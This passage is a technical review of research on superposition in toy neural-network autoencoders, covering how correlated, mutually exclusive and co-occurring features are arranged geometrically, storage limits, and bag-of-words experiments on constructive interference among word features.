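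Elhage and colleagues also warn anyone repeating the work that two hidden dimensions are much harder for gradient descent than three. In one of their examples, a model represents five independent features in two dimensions. When all five have a density of 0.05, the best solution is a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes denser, the others move away from it, and if it becomes sparser, they move closer. Once it is about 2.5 times as sparse as the rest, the best solution switches abruptly to two antipodal pairs and leaves out the sparse feature.

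Each of the two shapes has its own loss curve, and the switch happens where the curves cross. But individual training runs often end up in the shape with the higher loss. The same experiment shows that differences in density can distort or break an arrangement even when the features are uncorrelated. In real data, where density and co-occurrence both vary, it would be hard to tell from the geometry alone which was responsible.

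Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they are "far from a comprehensive theory" of superposition among features that differ in importance, sparsity or correlation. They think there is a good chance that the geometric results are partly peculiar to the toy model, and consider these results less likely to carry over to real networks than the existence of superposition itself. They list as an open question whether a model can pack anticorrelated features more efficiently, although the exclusive pairs in their own experiment suggest that it can.

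### Replications and other losses

Before publication, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, Tom McGrath, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI separately repeated parts of the work and confirmed basic results on superposition. In their comments on the paper, they report reproducing experiments with independent features, but not those with correlated or exclusive sets. Sachan also found that the boundaries between storing and dropping a feature look quite different with other activation functions, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact densities in the collapse experiment. A later notebook, *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024), is meant to recreate every plot in the paper.

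A model with a different task provides a more informative check. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to name the class with the most evidence in its input, without having to reproduce the input values. The classifier compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions, where m is smaller than k, and then computes a score for each class. The basic version has no ReLU, uses separate encoder and decoder matrices, and is trained with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct class.

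Stevinson and colleagues studied why small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool a network, and why changes designed for one network often fool another. They argue that correlations in the data shape the arrangement of features, and that this arrangement determines which changes work. As the geometry of separately trained models became more alike, the share of changes designed for one model that also fooled another rose from 5% to 98%.

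An independent replication of this classifier also varied how often partners occur together, which the collapse experiment had not done. It made each class fire with an adjustable probability whenever its partner did. In the narrowest models, partners' directions moved closer together as this probability rose, until each pair had merged and about three directions remained. In wider models, partners' directions stayed close to perpendicular, or further apart, at every probability.

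This result agrees with both ends of the 2022 order and supports the claim that stronger co-occurrence favours merging. It also shows that merging does not depend on squared error or on the ReLU. Merging is a little surprising here because the task includes distinguishing the classes, and a model that has merged two of them cannot compute which has more evidence.

Other losses can remove the reasons for the order. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a linear model with 100 features and two dimensions, using a loss that ignored false readings on every feature except one target per input. The target had a value between 0 and 1, and each of the other features was present with some fixed probability, at a value of at most 0.1. In one trained model, 31 of the 100 features gave the highest output when they were active alone, and with sparser inputs the number passed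 50. Unlike the 2022 model, this one does not need a ReLU to store more features than it has dimensions.

Commenters objected that the loss makes the task far too easy, because the hard part of superposition is recovering features without false readings on the inactive ones. Roe and Goldstein accept that their setting is entirely different from the linear models of 2022, and that the experiment works because the loss scores only the target.

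They did not test correlated or exclusive features, but the result for exclusive ones can be worked out. If only one feature is active at a time and the loss counts only that feature's output, any directions of length 1 give zero loss, even if all the features share the same one. Exclusive features benefit from pointing in opposite directions only if the loss also penalizes nonzero outputs for inactive features and the model has a ReLU that removes the negative ones.

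## Synthetic experiments with larger groups of features

A model with ten or more dimensions has much more freedom to arrange its features than one with two. In one experiment with such models, training made features perpendicular to the rest of their own set. In a second experiment, features overlapped with others in their own set and were perpendicular to those in the other set.

### Two correlated sets of ten

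Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model to store 20 features in ten dimensions. The features formed two correlated sets of ten, and either all the features in a set were active or none were. In the trained model's Gram matrix, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to one another. They call this a local almost-orthogonal basis because the near-orthogonality holds within each set, even though the model as a whole is in superposition.

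The overlap falls between the sets. If the first set's ten directions have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, they form a full set of axes for the ten-dimensional space, and the inner products of any other direction with them are its coordinates. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each feature in the second set has a squared overlap of 0.1 on average with the features in the first, which corresponds to an inner product of about 0.32 in size.

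Shi and colleagues give the minimum sum of squared overlaps for d unit-length directions in m dimensions as d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For 20 directions in ten dimensions the minimum is 20, which two local bases reach exactly. Training has therefore changed which features overlap without reducing the total. If the overlap were spread evenly over all pairs, each squared overlap would be only 0.053, but features in the same set would interfere every time the set was active.

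Overlap between the sets can also cause errors when only one set is active, because positive inner products make features in the silent set appear active. In a smaller experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model on two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, and it learned to avoid these errors. It first learned a linear solution like that of PCA, then ended with the six feature directions at the corners of an octahedron. Each of the octahedron's three perpendicular axes held one feature from each set, pointing in opposite directions. A silent set therefore receives only negative interference, which the ReLU removes, so errors occur only when both sets are active. Other runs took different routes, but this arrangement seemed to be a strong attractor.

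### Two exclusive sets of twenty

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) trained the same toy model on sets of mutually exclusive features before looking for similar structure in language models. Their main example has two sets of 20 features in 12 dimensions. Each set is independently inactive on 25% of inputs. On the other 75%, one randomly chosen feature from the set takes a value between 0 and 1.

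After training, each set of features had its own five-dimensional subspace, and these subspaces were perpendicular. Features in the same set overlapped. The model's squared error was 5.9% of the features' total variance.

| | Two correlated sets of 10 | Two exclusive sets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 10 | 12 |
| Features in the same set occur together | Always | Never |
| Features in different sets occur together | As often as chance predicts | As often as chance predicts |
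| Overlap within a set | Almost none | Substantial |
| Overlap between sets | Substantial | None |

In both cases, the pairs of features that overlap are those that occur together least. These pairs come from different sets when features within a set are correlated, and from the same set when features within a set are mutually exclusive. Overlap between mutually exclusive features causes no interference between active features because the two are never active together.

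Features in different sets are independent in both experiments, yet they overlap in one and are perpendicular in the other. So whether two features overlap depends both on how they co-occur and on whether the model could overlap other pairs with a smaller increase in loss.

Two variations by Huang and Hahn fit the same rule. In the first, they increased how often each set was inactive from 25% to 75% of the time. Some overlap then appeared between the sets, though it was weaker than the overlap within them. At 75%, when one set is active, the other is active only a quarter of the time, so features in different sets are closer to being mutually exclusive.

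The second variation had four exclusive sets, with 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, in ten dimensions. The model did not have room for four separate subspaces, so it put the two sets of 15 in overlapping ones. Each feature in those sets had a density of 0.05, compared with 0.15 in the sets of five. Two features from different sets of 15 therefore occurred together on 0.25% of inputs, less often than any other pair from different sets. With 16 dimensions, some features within the same set also became perpendicular.

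### The limit on exact storage

Exclusive features cannot distort one another's values, since only one is active at a time, but positive inner products between them still cause false readings. A negative bias cannot remove these without changing the true readings. Reproducing every value xᵢ between 0 and 1 exactly requires ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ = xᵢ, which holds for all such values only if wᵢ has length 1 and bᵢ is zero. The model then avoids false readings only if no inner product between features is positive.

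In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can meet that condition. If every inner product must be strictly negative, the maximum is m + 1. Naszódi and Polyanskii (2019), in *Perron and Frobenius Meet Carathéodory*, give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Rankin. Casazza, Tran and Tremain (2019), in *Regular Two-Distance Sets*, prove it by removing one dimension at a time:

1. Choose one of the vectors and project all the others onto the space perpendicular to it.
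2. The projection cannot make any inner product positive. It subtracts the product of two components along the chosen vector, and neither component is positive, so their product is zero or more.
3. At most one other vector shrinks to zero, because only a vector pointing exactly opposite the chosen one does so, and two such vectors would have a positive inner product with each other.

Each round uses one dimension and at most two vectors, so m dimensions can hold at most 2m vectors. A model reaches this limit by placing an antipodal pair on each of m perpendicular lines. For example, six features in three dimensions can form an octahedron.

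Five dimensions can store at most ten exclusive features exactly. Huang and Hahn's model had 20 in each five-dimensional subspace, so some error was unavoidable. Dividing all 12 dimensions equally between the two sets would not have removed it, since six dimensions can store only 12 features exactly. Features in different sets sometimes occur together and must be perpendicular for exact reconstruction, so storing both sets without error would take 20 dimensions.

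The other models that Huang and Hahn trained were also below the width needed for exact storage. In all the models in this table, each set was silent on 25% of inputs:

| Sizes of the exclusive sets | Dimensions | Dimensions needed for exact storage | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | 20 | 0.059 |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 22 | 0.166 |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 22 | 0.066 |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 22 | 0.016 |
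| 80, 80 | 32 | 80 | 0.025 |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 200 | 0.033 |

The error beyond the limit can be small. The two largest models store five or more features per dimension and leave about 3% of the variance unexplained. One likely reason is that overlaps between features shrink as the number of dimensions grows. The average squared overlap is 0.12 for 20 unit-length directions spread evenly through six dimensions, and 0.05 for 80 spread evenly through 16. A small negative bias can remove the false readings from weak overlaps without changing the true readings much.

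The limit probably does not explain all of the 0.059 either. Huang and Hahn trained the same model to convergence with each set silent on 0%, 50% or 75% of inputs, and it left 0.028, 0.028 and 0.035 unexplained. An error twice as high at 25% as at both 0% and 50% would be odd. The original run may have found a worse arrangement, which would fit with its two sets using only ten of the 12 dimensions.

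The limit also comes from the toy model's readout, since the activations can represent more features than it recovers. If only one feature is active, the direction of h shows which one, and the length of h shows its value. A decoder that selected the nearest feature direction could therefore recover any number of mutually exclusive features from two dimensions.

Even the toy model can exceed the limit if the features are only ever 0 or 1. Five exclusive on/off features fit exactly in a regular pentagon if each feature vector has a squared length of about 1.45 and the bias is about −0.45. The active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. This does not work for features with graded values, because the bias that removes the neighbours' false outputs is right for only one value of the active feature.

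### Exclusion against sparsity

Elhage and colleagues found that sparsity was necessary for superposition. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion "could be a more fundamental condition". Sparsity makes all features less likely to be active together, whereas mutual exclusion means that particular features are never active together, so those features can safely overlap.

Their toy experiments cannot show how much difference exclusion makes, because the exclusive features are also sparse. In the main example, each feature is active on only 3.75% of inputs. The experiments also do not include a comparison model whose features have the same densities but are independent.

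Dense exclusive features provide better evidence. For example, Anders and colleagues saw antipodal pairs form among features active on half of all inputs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses similar pairs among the dense latents of sparse autoencoders.

Sparsity hardly matters for a single exclusive set. When no feature in the set is active, h is zero, and the model correctly outputs zero as long as no bias is positive. Making the set active less often only adds inputs with no error, so the best arrangement stays the same. Sparsity alone also doesn't prevent information loss. If ten features always occur together with independent values, a model with fewer than ten dimensions loses information every time they are active, however rarely that happens.

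But superposition also occurs without exclusion. Every model that Guo and colleagues trained on independent features represented more features than it had dimensions. Their results depend heavily on sparsity. If Ē is the average number of active features and n is the total number, the width at which a model begins to represent every feature grows roughly as Ē log(n/Ē). Well above that width, the loss grows roughly as Ē².

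Exclusion helps less when there are more sets. In Huang and Hahn's main example, an average of 0.56 pairs of features are active together on each input. If the 40 features had the same densities but were independent, the average would be 1.10, so exclusion removes about half of these pairs. With 100 exclusive sets of 20, it would remove less than 1%, because nearly all pairs would be features from different sets.

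When there are more sets than dimensions, a model also cannot give each set its own perpendicular subspace, so some sets must overlap. The resulting interference depends on how often those sets are active together, which depends on sparsity. Huang and Hahn tested at most four sets, where exclusion has a large effect. They are right that exclusive features can share dimensions without being sparse, but sparsity also lets features that aren't exclusive share dimensions. In both cases, superposition works because the overlapping features are rarely or never active together.

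### The local non-superposition conjecture

Local almost-orthogonal bases could make real networks easier to study. PCA is normally a poor way to find features in superposition, because it returns at most m perpendicular directions, while there are more than m features and their directions overlap. But on a narrow slice of data, such as texts about a single subject, the active features might all belong to one correlated set. If their directions were nearly perpendicular, researchers could treat that slice as free of superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local non-superposition" assumption, and suggest that it could let researchers use methods such as PCA with confidence, if real networks behave like the toy model.

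This requires that no more features be active on the slice than there are dimensions. Fifteen features in ten dimensions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. By the formula from Shi and colleagues, their squared overlaps would sum to at least 7.5, all of it between features that are active together.

The other features must also be inactive on the slice, or at least constant, in which case they only shift the average activation. In the model with two correlated sets of ten features, an input that activates both sets has 20 feature values but only ten activations, so neither PCA nor any other linear method can separate those values. Features in a small enough set may still not be perpendicular. In the earlier two-dimensional experiments, there was room for each correlated pair to be perpendicular, but competition from the other pairs left partners 60° apart or merged them.

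In theoretical work, Costa and Tolooshams analyse a sparse autoencoder with unit-length directions, no biases and the same weights for encoding and decoding. They show that accurate reconstruction pushes latents towards perpendicular directions only if the latents are active together. It forces them to be fully perpendicular if their values also vary enough to span every combination. Without that variation, a larger group can keep some overlap. For example, if four latents always had values in the same proportion, positive and negative interference among them could cancel out. The result is about what an autoencoder learns, so it does not establish that a network's own features are perpendicular.

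Even when feature directions are perpendicular, PCA finds the individual features only if their values are uncorrelated and have different variances. In the 2022 data, the ten values in an active correlated set are independent and each has a variance of 1/12, so the activations vary equally in every direction of the ten-dimensional space. PCA on those inputs would return an arbitrary set of perpendicular axes, each of which could mix all ten features.

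The slice must also be narrow enough to exclude inputs on which the set is inactive. If the set were active on only half of the slice, the activations would vary 16 times as much along the sum of the ten directions as along any perpendicular direction. The first principal component would then mostly reflect whether the set was active, and the other nine would still be arbitrary.

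## Autoencoders trained on real word co-occurrence

Most pairs of words in real text occur together only sometimes, and each word is related to many others. Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on such words to see what geometry their co-occurrence produces. In narrow models, related words had similar directions, and the resulting interference often improved their reconstruction.

### Bags of words

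Their setting, Bag-of-Words Superposition, captures which words a stretch of text contains, but not their order or frequency. The text comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Prieto and colleagues discarded very common words and prepositions, then kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. They combined every 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs) into one sample. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, where a 1 means that the corresponding word appears in those 20 records.

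Each word is a feature, with value 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The experimenters therefore know every feature and its true value, as with synthetic data, but the co-occurrence comes from real text. Two words that are both present always have the same value, so pairs of words differ only in how often each word appears and how often the two appear together. The model is the 2022 autoencoder with all features equally important, and a version without the ReLU serves as a linear baseline.

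Neighbouring samples appear to share 19 of their 20 lines. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, lists 1,801,350 lines in the training text, and the experiment has 1,801,331 samples, exactly the number of 20-line windows produced by moving down one line at a time. A tenth of the samples are for validation. If they were chosen at random, about 99% of them have a near-duplicate in the training data, so good validation scores are weak evidence of performance on new text. The overlap should affect the geometry less, because it hardly changes how often words occur together.

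### Interference that carries the signal

If features are sparse and nearly independent, the interference on a feature depends little on whether that feature is active. The model then has to keep ‖wᵢ‖² near 1 to preserve the signal ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ, and use a negative bias and the ReLU to filter out the interference.

Interference can be much more useful when the features depend on one another. Take three words, "cat", "dog" and "animal", and suppose that no text contains both "cat" and "dog", and that "animal" appears exactly when one of them does. The only possible inputs are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). They all lie in the plane x₃ = x₁ + x₂, so a model with two dimensions can store them without loss. Projecting onto that plane gives this Gram matrix:

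| | cat | dog | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| dog | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| animal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The direction for "animal" is 60° from the directions for "cat" and "dog", which are 120° apart. When a text contains "cat" and "animal", the output for "cat" receives 2/3 from "cat" and 1/3 from "animal", which add up to 1. The output for "dog" receives −1/3 from "cat" and +1/3 from "animal", which cancel. The reconstruction is perfect without a bias or ReLU, even though no two of the directions are orthogonal.

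The general argument takes one step. The best linear model has a Gram matrix P = WᵀW that projects onto the top m principal components of the data. If the data have rank at most m, they lie entirely within those components, so projecting an input doesn't change it and Px = x. For feature i, this equation says that

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + interferenceᵢ = xᵢ

and therefore

interferenceᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The interference is zero when the feature is inactive, and when it is active, the interference supplies exactly the part of the value that the feature's own signal lacks. Prieto and colleagues call interference constructive when it supports a feature's reconstruction in this way. (Strictly, the argument applies to each feature minus its mean, and the linear model's bias puts the mean back.)

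Real word data only approximately have rank at most m. A limited number of principal components hold most of the variance, and a long tail of small ones holds the rest. Projecting onto the top m components leaves an error eᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ for each feature, and the interference becomes (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ − eᵢ. The expected squared errors add up to the total variance of the discarded components, so constructive interference works better when the top m components hold more of the variance. Some of the remaining error consists of small false readings for absent words. A negative bias and a ReLU can remove many of these, so one model can use both constructive interference and filtering.

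### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues classify features in superposition by the kind of decoder that can recover them. They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. Perfect recovery gives 1, and always guessing the feature's mean gives 0. A feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches a chosen R², and in non-linear superposition if only non-linear decoders do.

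The three animal words are in linear superposition, whereas Shi and colleagues show that an antipodal pair of sparse, independent on/off features is in non-linear superposition at any threshold above one half. With h = x₁ − x₂, the ReLU decoder reaches an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at density p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become sparser. The best linear decoder reaches 1/2 at every density, because half the variance of h comes from the other feature.

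The linear decoder in this definition doesn't have to be the transpose of W. To test a trained model, Prieto and colleagues freeze its encoder and train a new linear decoder on the activations.

### Why weight decay favours projection

Filtering and projection need different total squared weights. The sum of the squared entries of W equals the sum of the features' squared lengths, which is the trace of WᵀW (the sum of its diagonal entries). If the model filters, each of the n features it represents needs a squared length of about 1, so the total is about n. If the model projects onto m components, WᵀW has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the total is exactly m, because a matrix's trace is the sum of its eigenvalues.

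For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total squared lengths are about 10,000 and 200. The average squared length under projection is therefore 0.02. If the data had rank 200, a typical word would get only about 2% of its reconstruction from its own signal and the rest from other words.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, which acts roughly like adding λ times this total to the loss. Between two solutions with similar errors, it therefore favours the one with smaller weights. It also changes the projection itself. Kunin (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proves that linear autoencoders with this penalty learn the principal directions but shrink the corresponding eigenvalues. For the toy model without its ReLU, the calculation is short. Let g be the eigenvalue of WᵀW for a component with variance v. The component adds v(1 − g)²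 + λg to the loss, which is smallest at

g = 1 − λ/(2v)

or at g = 0 if v is below λ/2. Weight decay thus removes the weakest components first, as making the model narrower would. Those are often the components that separate similar words, just as the difference between two correlated features has less variance than their sum.

The argument about weights depends on the data being correlated. If 10,000 features are independent and equally frequent, projecting them onto 200 dimensions leaves 98% of their variance unexplained, and small weights don't make up for that. Liu and colleagues varied weight decay in toy models with 1,000 independent features and 10 to 100 dimensions. With little or no weight decay, nearly every feature had a direction longer than 1/2. With strong weight decay, only about as many features as dimensions did. These models also ended up with less weight, but by dropping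 features, because independent features share no variance.

### Twelve features in a ring

Prieto and colleagues first tested these ideas on the synthetic data with 12 features whose correlations form a ring. They generate each input by picking a point on a circle, and features closer to that point are more likely to be active. The ReLU model switched from arranging the features in a circle to arranging them in antipodal pairs at six dimensions. With 12 dimensions, all the features became perpendicular and the circle disappeared from the weights.

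Six is also the smallest number of dimensions that can hold 12 features as antipodal pairs, with one pair on each of six perpendicular lines. Features on opposite sides of the ring can share a line with little reconstruction error because they rarely occur together. With the settings that Prieto and colleagues list for variants of this dataset, about 4.3 of the 12 features are active on an average input, but opposite features occur together on only 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if they were independent. Placing them in opposite directions would leave only about 2% of the variance unexplained.

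The features are far from sparse, and the antipodal pairs work because their members are almost never active together. Below six dimensions, the model doesn't have enough lines for all the pairs and uses the linear solution instead. Versions of the data based on a figure of eight and on a sphere gave the same pattern. The linear and ReLU models had similar Gram matrices at two and three dimensions but different ones at larger widths.

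### The circle of months

In real text, January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the other months follow a similar pattern. If the correlation between two months depended only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, the principal components of the month data would be waves around the year. The pair with one cycle per year would place the months in a circle.

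PCA on the month columns of the WikiText data arranges the months in order around a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they applied PCA to the twelve month directions learned by a ReLU model with 1,000 dimensions. A third component makes the circle undulate, as a higher-frequency wave would. A linear model should reproduce the data's principal components, but a ReLU model could have filtered out the interference instead.

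They also trained a linear decoder to recover the months and obtained an R² of 0.98. No two months had perpendicular directions, so the months are in linear superposition by the paper's definition. Twelve separate on/off features are therefore enough to produce the circle, without a single "time of year" feature that takes circular values.

But neither result shows how much the months rely on constructive interference, because a PCA plot shows the pattern of the overlaps but not their size. For example, twelve directions of squared length 1.05 could have inner products that follow a cosine around the ring, from +0.043 between neighbours to −0.05 between opposite months. Every pair would be within three degrees of perpendicular. The top two principal components would still form a perfect circle, though they would account for only 22% of the variation among the directions.

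The high R² supports the same conclusion. A linear decoder can recover twelve on/off features from a plane with an R² of 0.98 only if two numbers nearly determine which months are present, and other words are unlikely to predict each month that well. The months in the trained model probably have a good deal of space of their own, with the circle as the strongest pattern in what they share.

### Words that depend on their context

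Constructive interference is easier to see in words that the model can't reconstruct when they appear alone. Prieto and colleagues compared how well the model reconstructs a word from real samples and from a one-hot input, which contains only that word. If interference were only harmful, the model would reconstruct the word best from the one-hot input.

"Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members have an R² of nearly zero on one-hot inputs but above 0.5 on validation samples. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", its reconstruction is closer to 1 than when the word appears alone. "Christmas" is frequent enough to have a longer direction, but its output is only 0.2 when it appears alone. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise it, and context again improves the reconstruction in 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context improves the reconstruction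 in every validation sample, and words like "barometric" and "inHg" contribute to this.

The bias and the ReLU are also essential here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that "Beatles" has a squared length of 0.6, that a text about the band adds 0.6 through interference, and that the bias is −0.6:

| Input | Sum before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "Beatles" alone | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0 |
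| Related words without "Beatles" | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0 |
| "Beatles" with related words | 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

The output is positive only if the word and its usual context are both present. A linear decoder cannot do this, so a word can benefit from constructive interference without being in linear superposition. The model misses the word in unusual contexts, but these are rare.

One-hot inputs are an imperfect baseline because the model is never trained on them. In a sample of 20 records, many words are active, and their combined interference may be positive on average even for unrelated words. A negative bias that offsets this interference would make a word's output too low when the word appears alone. The output could therefore improve somewhat in context even if words were independent.

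The comparison between contexts is better evidence, because "Christmas" has a higher output among related words than in an unusual context, and a general background would not explain that difference. Seasonal words also point towards the months they appear with. Interference from December raises the output for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel out, so a text that lists every month does not produce a false reading.

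### Clusters of related words

Prieto and colleagues plotted the word directions with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat map so that near neighbours stay close. They coloured the words by category. A language model proposed the categories, and the researchers corrected them by hand. At 200 dimensions, verbs, proper names and sports terms formed distinct clusters. Medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller clusters within the science region.

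This happens because a linear model projects words onto the top m principal components, so a word's direction consists of its weights in those components. Two words that appear in the same kinds of text have similar weights and therefore similar directions. Word embeddings had already shown this connection between co-occurrence and geometry. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2014 result that word2vec implicitly factorizes a table of word co-occurrence statistics. The new finding is that an autoencoder with a ReLU, which could filter interference, also arranges words in this way.

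The clusters weakened as the width rose to 800 but reappeared when the model of that width was trained with weight decay. Across a range of widths, clusters remained visible at larger widths with weight decay than without it, as the argument about weights predicts. The comparison used a large weight decay of 4, while a small transformer that Prieto and colleagues trained on a related task used 0.05.

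The evidence for clustering is mostly visual. UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are, especially with the small minimum distance between points used here. Two other mapping methods, t-SNE and PaCMAP, also showed clusters, so the clusters don't depend on UMAP alone. But without a numerical measure of clustering, it is hard to say how much weight decay affected it.

Words can form clear clusters even if the model reconstructs them badly. Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with an R² below 0.3, and these still clustered by meaning. A rare chemical term, for example, may have a short vector that points towards those of other chemistry words. The model then stores that the text is about chemistry but little about whether it contains that term. Such a word may not be in superposition by the formal definition, which requires that a decoder can recover it. A feature's position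 near related features is therefore weak evidence that a network represents it accurately.

### Frequency, width and context

Words within one model differ in how well a linear decoder can recover them. Using a threshold of 0.5 on a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably fell below the threshold with either a linear or a non-linear decoder.

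The test can't show that the 522 words use constructive interference, because a linear decoder can also read a word that has a dimension nearly to itself. Such a word still counts as being in superposition if its direction has any nonzero inner product with another, which is almost certain among 10,000 trained directions. The model has more than 522 dimensions, so it had room to make the directions of all 522 words perpendicular to one another.

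The threshold is also low. If 1,600 uncorrelated words formed 800 perfect antipodal pairs, a linear decoder would reach an R² of 0.5 for each word. Since "Beatles" and "Christmas" depend on both context and the ReLU, some words in non-linear superposition probably use constructive interference too. The two categories describe what a decoder needs to read a word, which is only loosely related to where the word's signal comes from.

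Frequency matters because errors on a common word add more to the loss. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, in models of increasing width. For each group, they computed the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of its Gram matrix, which is zero if all the directions in the group are perpendicular. In narrow models, both groups had an ordered structure that matched their correlations. As the width increased, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals kept their ordered structure.

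When each sample contained more text records, it took fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to stronger shared structure. But longer samples also contain more active words, so density changes along with correlation. Higher density by itself favours linear solutions, as the 2022 experiment with three correlated pairs showed.

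### Other text and another architecture

Prieto and colleagues repeated the main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with ten records per sample. They again found clusters of related words and a circle of calendar words, although they call these months in the text and days of the week in the figure's caption. Here each window started ten records after the previous one, so samples did not overlap. The geometry therefore does not depend on the near-duplicates in the WikiText data.

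The paper also describes a small transformer trained on WikiText-103 to predict, at each position, which of 16,000 words had appeared in the text so far. The paper calls it a two-layer transformer but describes a single block, with 768 dimensions. The transformer's word directions formed clusters, and the months formed an ordered circle.

Unlike the autoencoder, the transformer has attention, word order in its input and a cross-entropy loss. But its task is still to store a bag of words in a low-dimensional space. A language model has to predict the next word, which may not require a complete record of earlier ones. The experiment therefore shows that the geometry persists when the architecture changes, but it doesn't test tasks such as next-word prediction.

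### Why the 2022 models kept correlated features apart

These results seem to contradict those of Elhage and colleagues (2022), whose models made correlated features perpendicular when they could. Model width explains part of the disagreement. The 2022 models also placed correlated features side by side when there was no room to make them perpendicular. Similarly, narrow word models give related words similar directions, while wider ones make the months nearly perpendicular. Weight decay pushes the models back towards shared directions by penalizing separate ones more.

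The 2022 experiment also used different data, with two correlated sets of ten features. Each set has one large principal component, which mostly reflects whether the set is active, and nine smaller ones of equal size. At a density of 0.05, the two large components hold 77% of the variance. A linear model with ten dimensions can keep those and eight of the 18 smaller ones, which leaves 13% of the variance unexplained. A model that uses filtering and places each feature opposite one from the other set leaves only 2.6% unexplained, because it makes errors only when both sets are active.

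Word data have no such block of components with equal variance. Their variance falls gradually from one component to the next, so a projection can discard a long tail of components with little error and still keep related words distinguishable. Unlike the two features in a 2022 pair, neighbouring months differ in several components, including the leading ones that form the circle.

In the calculation for an isolated pair, 60° was better than 120° only if the chance of one feature being active given the other was above about 0.68. "December" surely does not imply "Christmas" that reliably, but the threshold may not apply to real text, where a word may have dozens of partners to supply the missing signal instead of just one.

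Suppose "Christmas" has an inner product of 0.05 with each of 20 related words. One related word alone adds 0.05, which a bias of −0.1 removes. Ten together add 0.5, which helps a lot if "Christmas" is present but gives a false reading of 0.4 if it is not. The relevant probability is that of "Christmas" given all ten words, which can be high even if no single word predicts it well. Thresholds for isolated pairs therefore don't carry over directly to large groups of weakly related features.

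### Tied weights and the missing theory

In all the autoencoders here, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, and Prieto and colleagues name models with separate weights as a direction for future work. Tying the weights fixes the geometry. In a linear autoencoder with separate matrices, one can multiply the encoder by any invertible m × m matrix and the decoder by its inverse without changing the outputs. This can change the angles between the feature directions, so co-occurrence alone can't determine them.

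Weight decay removes most of this freedom. Kunin proves that in a linear autoencoder with a penalty on the squared weights, the encoder and decoder are transposes of each other wherever the gradient is zero. Tying the weights of such a model therefore makes little difference. The proof does not cover models with a ReLU, but the small classifier described earlier had separate matrices and its geometry still depended on width in a similar way, which is some evidence that tying is not essential.

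Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when constructive interference or filtering dominates. The most developed theory for large numbers of features, by Guo and colleagues, can't provide one because it treats interference as random noise, which rules out constructive interference.

The theory does predict that as a model becomes wider, it represents the most frequent features first, which fits the 522 words and the earlier separation of the months. But it differs from the word experiments on the features that a model has no room for. In the narrow models that Guo and colleagues trained on independent features, some directions shrank almost to nothing, even when all the features were equally frequent. In narrow word models, many poorly reconstructed words still point towards related ones. A theory of both cases would need to account for the covariance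 between features as well as how often each is active.

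## Tests of whether co-occurrence causes the geometry

In the bag-of-words models, the months form a circle that matches how often they occur together, but this doesn't prove that co-occurrence causes the circle. Researchers have tested this by editing the co-occurrence statistics to see whether the circle disappears, and by training networks on uncorrelated inputs to see whether circles appear anyway.

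### From intervals to circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from a regularity in text: how often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove their results for word embeddings, the vectors that simple models such as word2vec learn for each word from the words that appear near it. In effect, these models learn from a table of normalized co-occurrence:

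Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they were independent. An entry of M is 0 for independent words, 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts, and −2 for words that never appear together. Training makes the embeddings' Gram matrix approximate M, and embeddings with d dimensions keep only the d strongest components of M.

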